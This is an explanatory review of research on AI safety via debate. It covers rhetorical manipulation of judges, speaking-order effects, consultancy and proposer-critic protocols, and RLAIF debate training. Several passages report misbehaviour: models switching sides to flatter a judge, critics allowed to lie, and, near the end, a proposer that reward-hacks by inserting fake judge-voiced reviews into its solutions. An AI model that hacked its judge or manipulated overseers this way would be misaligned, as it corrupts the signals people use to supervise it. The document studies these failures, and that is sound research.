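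The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is also less certain for human judges. People were less accurate with two weaker debaters, which fits the trend. But they did about equally well with both, even though model judges had rated the two 139 points apart, so models and people are apparently persuaded by somewhat different things.

### Changing the rhetoric and keeping the facts

Finding a better quotation is a fair way for a debater to persuade. To isolate unfair persuasion, researchers at Brown University kept the facts of each case fixed and changed how one side presented them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes the experiment, which used four detective stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The thief, Fiona, wore heels that leave dents in thick carpet, while the other suspect, a colonel, wore a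 baggy suit with large pockets.

In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought that person guilty. Each side set out facts that favoured it, argued for its suspect's guilt, and then gave a rebuttal. Debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any. The researchers produced one plain debate per story and 16 altered versions of it, applying each of four interventions to either side in two variants. This gave 68 debates in all.

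None of the 400 participants read the original story before judging. The researchers excluded 31 of them for failing a comprehension check or reading too fast, which left 369. Each participant judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the right culprit.

| Intervention | What the debater does | Shift towards that debater (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
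| Anchoring | Keeps returning to the facts it gave first and fits everything else around them | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as offering only two options when there are more | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses legal, forensic or technical terms that add no information | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Writes more and adds an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
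| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

When the results are pooled, the interventions clearly moved verdicts. Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 174 (59%) sided with the debater using the rhetoric, compared with about 50% expected if the rhetoric had no effect. Each intervention was tested on 72 to 76 people, so none of the four effects is statistically significant alone, and it is unclear which intervention works best.

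The published counts also show that the rhetoric did not help the false side more than the true side. Accuracy was 51% in the plain debates and 52% in the altered ones. If about half the participants saw the rhetoric on the true side, as the design intended, the counts imply that accuracy rose to about 60% when the rhetoric supported the true accusation and fell to about 43% when it supported the false one, so the gain and the loss were nearly equal.

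The 51% is more worrying than the 8.6 points. People who read an ordinary debate chose between two suspects hardly better than chance, so honesty would have given a debater almost no advantage even before anyone used a trick. But the researchers chose misleading suspects and had no group that judged without a debate, so the debates may still have improved on people's unaided guesses.

### Noticing the manipulation

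After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the arguments. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% reported noticing some, but so did 49% of those whose debate had not been altered. Only 30% could say which side was using the rhetoric, and 11% could name the type. People who were familiar with the technique followed it as often as those who were not.

People who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others did (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% versus 51% accuracy). This makes sense when the rhetoric supports the truth half the time, because discounting it moves people away from right answers about as often as from wrong ones. Training judges to spot rhetoric may make them harder to manipulate without making them more accurate.

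Even participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. By contrast, in the story debates of Khan and colleagues, where judges could base their confidence on verified quotations, human verdicts held with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time.

Attending to the right kind of evidence helped judges in some stories. Among people who explained their verdict in the necklace case, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. One participant sided against the colonel because the argument about his pockets was "more persuasive" than the one about dents in the carpet. The case against the colonel was the one that had been made more verbose. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% correct against 76%), so telling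 judges to look for physical evidence would not be a general remedy.

### What the detective debates leave open

The researchers screened the altered debates on six language models. They kept a debate only if the rhetoric moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric selected to work, not typical rhetoric. I would not count this heavily against the experiment, because training a debater to win would also select for rhetoric that works, probably with more attempts.

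A more serious limitation is that the opponent never got to respond to the rhetoric. The researchers altered one side's speeches but left the other side's exactly as they were in the plain debate. A debater could therefore misrepresent its opponent's position without being corrected in the opponent's next speech. Debate is supposed to work because opponents expose such tricks. The experiment measures how far judges are swayed when the opponent overlooks them, and an opponent who could respond might remove some or all of the effect.

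The result also comes from only four stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% in the quarterback story to 29% in one about a missing briefcase. With differences that large, the result may not hold for a fifth story, let alone for a scientific dispute.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

Participants in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. If these figures are taken at face value, speaking order mattered more than any of the rhetoric.

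However, the researchers never varied the order within a story. The true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two. The quarterback and necklace stories also had the highest accuracy, so nobody can tell whether people did well on them because the true side spoke first or because the cases were easier. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories were the two in which the true side spoke first.

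On the plain debates, the language models used for screening showed the reverse of the human pattern, which is a reason for doubt. They gave 5 right verdicts out of 12 when the true side spoke first and 8 out of 12 when it spoke second. The samples are small, though, and models may react to order differently from people.

The evidence that speaking order affects model judges is better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. They reversed the speaking order as well as the sides. In five of the six pairings of debaters, the judge, a smaller language model, favoured the second speaker far more often than chance would explain. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word.

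The usual remedy is to have both debaters write each round at the same time, then show the judge the arguments in both orders and average the verdicts. Khan and colleagues did this with model judges. Human judges would be influenced by their first reading if they judged the same debate twice, so for them the team randomised the positions, and found little sign that position affected their judgements. Repeating the detective debates with each story in both orders would show whether people favour the first speaker when debaters speak in turn.

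### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Most debate experiments assign one model the true answer and the other a false one. The false side may then lose because falsehoods are hard to defend, or because the model doesn't believe its assigned answer and argues less forcefully. Carro and colleagues tried to measure the role of belief by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

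They asked four models 300 such questions, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own answers.

A second test gave contrary evidence. A different model compared single arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest a parallel with people, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie, but doubt how far it applies to language models.

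A simpler explanation for the higher ratings is that the judge already agreed with the side the debaters believed. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated simultaneous debates, whoever was arguing for it. On many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, one side is plainly easier to defend, and the debaters and the judge would all tend to believe it. The experiment did not measure the judge's own views, so it cannot separate the advantage of arguing sincerely from the advantage of arguing for what the judge already thinks.

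If the effect of belief is nonetheless real, then in experiments that assign answers, the correct answer wins partly because debaters who already know it defend the wrong one badly. Copies of one model are likely to share mistaken beliefs, and on questions where they do, the same effect would handicap the debater assigned the correct answer. Good results on questions that debaters can answer would then overstate how well debate works on questions they get wrong.

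Letting debaters choose their own side would not guarantee sincerity. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's own view, the model often switched to the side the judge would presumably like. Models rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. In a 2026 experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not show them to the debaters, which rules out this kind of tailoring. A developer who trains debaters against the same judges for long enough would find it hard to keep the judges' beliefs hidden from the debaters.

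### When persuasive skill helps the truth

Persuasive skill favours the truth when the best way to persuade is to produce evidence that only the true side has. A passage that contradicts the wrong answer is such evidence if the judge can trust it and the honest debater is good enough to find it. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need their own equivalents, such as experimental data in physics. They also point out that a model may know things from its training that it cannot cite and no tool can easily verify, and in a debate about those things the judge would again have only the debaters' claims to go on.

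If both sides have the same facts and disagree about what they mean, the detective debates suggest that rhetorical skill is roughly neutral. It still creates a bad incentive. A debater there gained eight or nine points from manipulative rhetoric whether its answer was true or false, so training would reward both sides for using it. If the effects then cancelled out, judges would be no more accurate than before and would have worse arguments to read. Length is an obvious candidate, since the ratings that Khan and colleagues measured rose when they let debaters write more. (No detective debate had rhetoric on both sides, so whether the effects cancel is a guess.)

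Persuasive skill becomes harmful when nobody can rebut it, as in consultancy, or when a rhetorical tactic works only for the false side, which can reward selective lying. The danger is probably greatest in subjects without checkable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that model judges may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one in those subjects. Even when answers can be checked, a debater needs more than the truth to win. In one of that paper's experiments, a model earned reward for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or refuting the other model, and its reward rose only slowly.

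## Does debate help non-expert judges find the right answer?

Most debate experiments involve no training. Researchers instruct a model, or pay a person, to argue for an answer, then count how often a less informed judge picks the right one. This shows how accurate a reward for winning would be at the start of training, but not what a model would learn from it. The results range from large gains in accuracy to losses, and the first ones were discouraging.

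### The early experiments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each writer defended an assigned answer, right or wrong, and picked up to three passages from the story as support. Judges recruited online had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the selected passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not help further, and judges did best with the story and passages but no arguments.

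The opposing arguments in this experiment were written independently, so neither side rebutted the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore had writers add a reply to each argument. The 16 judges, who were the best performers in a trial round, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They gave the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and replies, and 74.8% with passages alone, a difference that chance could explain. When the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments.

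In both experiments, judges could look at part of the story themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a 2023 experiment in which judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short verified quotations. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's student debating team. Judges could question both sides and end the debate when they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, against 50% for guessing. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

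When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, which made consultancy look better than it should. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

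The human result is encouraging but not very secure. The ten-point difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team introduced consultancy four months after it started collecting debates, using a partly different set of debaters. Some of the judges' mistakes look avoidable. In a third of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

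Kenton and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models and tried nine kinds of task, with 128 questions for each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task, which Khan and colleagues had shown only for questions about hidden stories. Debate did much less well when compared with a judge answering alone.

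| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger system. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most relevant, and debate helped them only slightly or not at all. Even when the debate was about a text hidden from the judge, every judge did better when given the text instead of the debate.

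### When the model chooses its own side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the model argues for its own answer. In open debate, one debater argues for its own answer and the other has to oppose it.

Under open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Under open debate, they were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but slightly worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly. Overall, judges reached fewer right verdicts under open debate than under open consultancy on the tasks with hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge reached about as many and the weaker judges reached fewer.

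These results are compatible because the model was usually right. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time, or more than five times for every mistake. A protocol that lowers the judge's accuracy by one percentage point when the model is right therefore has to raise it by more than five points when the model is wrong to break even. Someone who only wants an answer would probably do as well with open consultancy. Mistakes matter more in training, because a judge who approves them rewards the model for making them.

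### Judges who already have an opinion

In the story experiments, judges had no opinion about the answer before the debate. People who supervise AI systems will often have one, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, could stop a debate from correcting their mistakes.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They chose 68 participants from 650 candidates, 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a claim was true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds and judged the claim again. The models had reference sources to cite. The study included 448 debate sessions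 and 448 consultant sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The gain from debate was about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The paper's abstract gives a benefit of 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics, but these figures are the differences between final accuracy under debate and under consultancy. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among people with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. This difference between the groups was not statistically reliable (p = 0.13).

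Debate corrected judges less often when they were more confident in their initial wrong answer. It put them right 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate and 33.3% if it was strong, which is consistent with confirmation bias. Judges' final confidence was also only slightly informative. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than their score after consultancies.

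In a 2026 NeurIPS paper, Carro and colleagues studied weaker beliefs on less familiar subjects. They asked participants a general question, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that flies faster than sound, and then a related specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and lost interest. Each participant then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and answered the specific question again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants in the debate condition held the mistaken general belief.

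Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Most of the improvement in the debate group came from people with a mistaken general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44.4%. Accuracy among the others in that group rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

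The debate group's initial accuracy of 41.3% is below chance because the design ensured that many judges began with a misconception. This left a lot of room for improvement, more than in the consultancy group, which started ten points higher. With so few judges, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. However, the debate did more than move misinformed judges to guessing. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it.

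Two more groups read debates and answered individually before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate than the headline result of 16 points because it comes from a much larger sample.

Both research teams recorded answers before and after, so it is possible to see where the advantage over consultancy comes from.

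| Experiment and protocol | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (92 people) | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all 324 people) | 17.9% | 7.7% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

A single consultant corrected people about as often as a debate did, but it misled them far more often, because half the time it was defending a falsehood and nobody contradicted it. In these experiments, the opposing debater helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from being persuaded to change their answers.

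This makes the choice of topics important. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves, without checks by experts in each field, and every claim had one true and one false version of similar length and detail. It is also unclear whether the correction extends to related claims. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly above chance.

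### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges. The results in the table are for judges that were not told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
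| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell under debate, but not by a statistically significant amount, and it also fell under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, ended up no better than chance.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not, but the two kinds of judge differed in how much they knew beforehand. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training. When a judge is already right on 85% of questions, debate mostly exposes it to a capable model arguing against an answer it has right. The human judges knew little, so they had fewer correct answers to be talked out of.

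To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also told the models to hold a correct or mistaken general belief, which brought their initial accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gains similar to the human one. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. But the prompt told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so a judge that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction.

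Rahman and colleagues had earlier simulated their human participants by giving GPT-4o each person's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. The simulated people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the real people and 69.8% for GPT-4o with no assigned character. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so the simulated judges were not supervising a stronger model.

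### A proposer and a critic

Researchers had assigned debaters the answers to argue for, partly to keep the experiment simple. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dropped this requirement. One model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree. Both then defend their positions over two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the full solution.

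The main comparison is with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from programming competitions and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which ask for the rule behind a few example grids. In every pairing of models, the debater could solve many more problems than the judge. On the puzzles, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

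Plain accuracy can be misleading in this setup. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. The judge is right 60% of the time but has detected nothing. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For the correct solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approved, FP the number of wrong solutions it approved, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejected. The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives a score for the wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge who approves everything gets 0.75 for the correct solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, which averages to 0.375. A judge who approves 54 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 24 of the 40 wrong ones scores 0.76.

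The table shows the judge's macro-F1 for each pairing. The judge reads only the proposer's solution in the "solution only" condition, and the solution plus the critic's opening statement in the "one critique" condition.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
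| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. A simpler judge prompt cut the large Qwen pairing's gain from 14 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 more reliable, so they give the range as 7 to 16 points.

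Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. A proposer's explanation makes a solution sound better, whether or not it works. The critic gave the judge specific evidence of errors, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and they did not reject many more correct ones.

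One critique produced nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. The theoretical case for debate relies on successive rounds that narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, so these experiments barely test the mechanism meant to make debate work on very hard questions. The problems may have been small enough for a single objection to settle.

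### When a critic is useful to a judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

For the first condition, they compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own verdicts with that of the judge reading the solution alone. The critic scored clearly higher in the three successful pairings, 0.7 points higher in the small Qwen pairing, and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pairing. A critic that is no more accurate than the judge has no extra accuracy to pass on. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

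For the second condition, they reviewed samples of verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so in 78% to 100% of the verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The small Qwen judge showed a similar fall. These judges treated the critic's statement as testimony and summarised it instead of running the proposed counterexample, as a useful judge would have done.

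Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the experiment cannot show whether either one matters without the other. The evidence for the second condition is also weaker than it looks, because the verification rates cover only correct verdicts and not what the judges did when they were wrong.

In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report figures that support the opposite conclusion. They measured the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly. For the large Qwen pairing, one of the successful ones, recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping", even though its prompts told it to verify the solution itself. In all three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three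 points of the critic's, which copying would also produce.

A weak judge who copies a stronger critic will improve as long as the critic is honest. Nobody told these critics to deceive, and each chose its side based on its own assessment. A commenter on the later account, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this makes the method a "scaffolded grader", not a debate. The commenter argued that scalable oversight has to be tested against models that are trying to mislead. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is not adversarial and plan to train models on both it and the zero-sum version.

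The same commenter raised a fair concern that macro-F1 favours debate. It gives a higher score to a judge who approves half of the solutions at random than to one who approves 90% at random, and consultancy pushes judges towards approval. But this doesn't explain the results, because debate also beat consultancy in plain accuracy, by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles and by 7.6 points for the large Qwen pairing on code. The other two pairings gained 1.3 points or less, which chance could explain.

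### Why the studies disagree

Differences in what the judge is missing explain much of the conflict between these results. When the judge can't see the story, they start at 50% accuracy and any relevant quotation helps, so debate does well almost regardless of how good the arguments are. If nothing is hidden, debate has to improve on what the judge can work out alone, and a judge who is nearly as capable as the debaters doesn't need their help. Rahman and colleagues' results fall somewhere between these cases because their debaters could cite sources that the judges had not read.

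Debate can help even when no information is hidden from the judge. In the proposer-critic experiments, the judge could in principle have found everything the critics showed it. But an input that makes a program fail can take a long time to find and only a moment to test. It lets the judge check a claim about code, much as a verified quotation lets it check a claim about a story. Debate without hidden information has shown its largest gains on problems where objections are hard to find but easy to check. The factual claims that Carro and colleagues used don't lead to objections of this kind, because a judge who doubts a statement about aviation policy in the 1970s has no way to test it during the debate.

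The baseline matters at least as much. Debate's macro-F1 hardly changed when Elasky and colleagues reran the judging for the large Qwen pairing with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Full debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.032 |
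| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

The top row shows a large benefit and the bottom row shows almost no benefit. Nearly all of the difference comes from how well the judge performs without a critic. The lower two rows use a judge as strong as the debaters, so they don't represent weak supervision, but changing only the prompt halves the benefit even for the weaker judge.

Consultancy can be worse than no help. In the later account, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems. With gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it read the solution with no arguments, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, so debate beat consultancy but did not improve on the solution alone. Debate's advantage over consultancy is not explained by giving the judge more to read. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second independent consultant made no significant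 difference for the large Qwen pairing and lowered the small pairing's score by 5.6 points.

Rahman and colleagues' results with human judges depend heavily on making the consultant argue for falsehoods half the time. Their published counts imply that judges were right in 83.9% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and in 37.4% when it defended a falsehood. A roughly equal mix of the two gives the reported 60%. At those rates, judges would have matched the 70.1% they reached with debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the claims, and would have reached about 76% if it had been right about 84% of them. The real break-even point is probably higher than 70%, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of the mistakes a model makes by choice than of the falsehoods it is told to defend. This may be because models go wrong on harder questions. Still, for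 questions that a model usually gets right, a single adviser that argues for the answer it chooses may serve a human judge as well as a debate does.

How judges behave explains some of the remaining conflict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judge models get little practice at weighing two opposing cases because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. When they asked judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because weak judges then preferred their own reasoning to the better reasoning they were given.

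Telling a judge to be more careful can backfire in the same way. The original prompt in the code experiments instructed the judge to distrust the proposer and to work through an example before deciding. Elasky and colleagues examined cases where the proposer and the critic both correctly endorsed a solution but the judge rejected it after reading the full debate. The judge tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and to overrule both models because of them.

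Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the criticism. Both tests take little effort on problems with known answers. For research plans or long-term forecasts, where people would most want the help, nobody has the answers needed for the first test, so a supervisor would have to assume that a critic that outperforms the judge on code also does so on these tasks.

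## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

When a model argues for an answer only because a prompt told it to, winning has no effect on the model. In the prompted experiments of Elasky and colleagues, for example, nothing later depended on whether the judge believed the critics. During training, by contrast, the model writes many arguments, the winning ones earn reward, and each update makes similar arguments more likely. A type of bluff that appears in one argument out of a thousand will barely affect the results of a prompted experiment, but enough updates can make it common. Only training can therefore show whether debate rewards honesty or judge hacking, which is reward hacking that exploits the judge's systematic mistakes.

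### An early result with hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts so that its stated confidence better matched how often it was right. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side, whether or not that side was correct.

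Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant in the same way had no clear effect. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start of training. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The debaters' win rates with this judge closely matched their win rates when GPT-4o was the judge, but the consultants' win rates matched much less well. This suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

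In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the exchange between debaters added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% in debates and 75% in double consultancy. Debates with no chance to reply gave the same accuracy as debates with two rounds. Each debater was assigned a side and could show verified quotations to the judge. The experiment shows that pressure to win can make a debater look harder for evidence, but because the sides were assigned, it cannot show whether a model would choose the honest answer.

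### Training a model against a weaker judge

In an August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton let the model choose its answer and hid nothing from the judge. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a language model in place of the human evaluator. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training.

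1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

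If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers compared this game with training without a critic, training in which the proposer also wrote a rebuttal, and training in which an answer checker replaced the judge. Only the last used the true answers as a reward. In the others, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer. The critic's job is to make the reward accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's answers turn out correct.

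### How a falling correlation reveals hacking

A rising reward may mean that the proposer is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Brown-Cohen and Kenton tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the F1 score for correct solutions, and TN is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

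Suppose the proposer solves 70 problems out of 100. At first, the judge approves 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later, the proposer still solves 70, but the judge approves 68 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The judge's approval rate rises from 72% to 95%, while the MCC falls to 0.15. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

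In the runs without a critic, reward kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. The proposer had learned to write imaginary reviews of its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained remarks in the voice of a judge or critic 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

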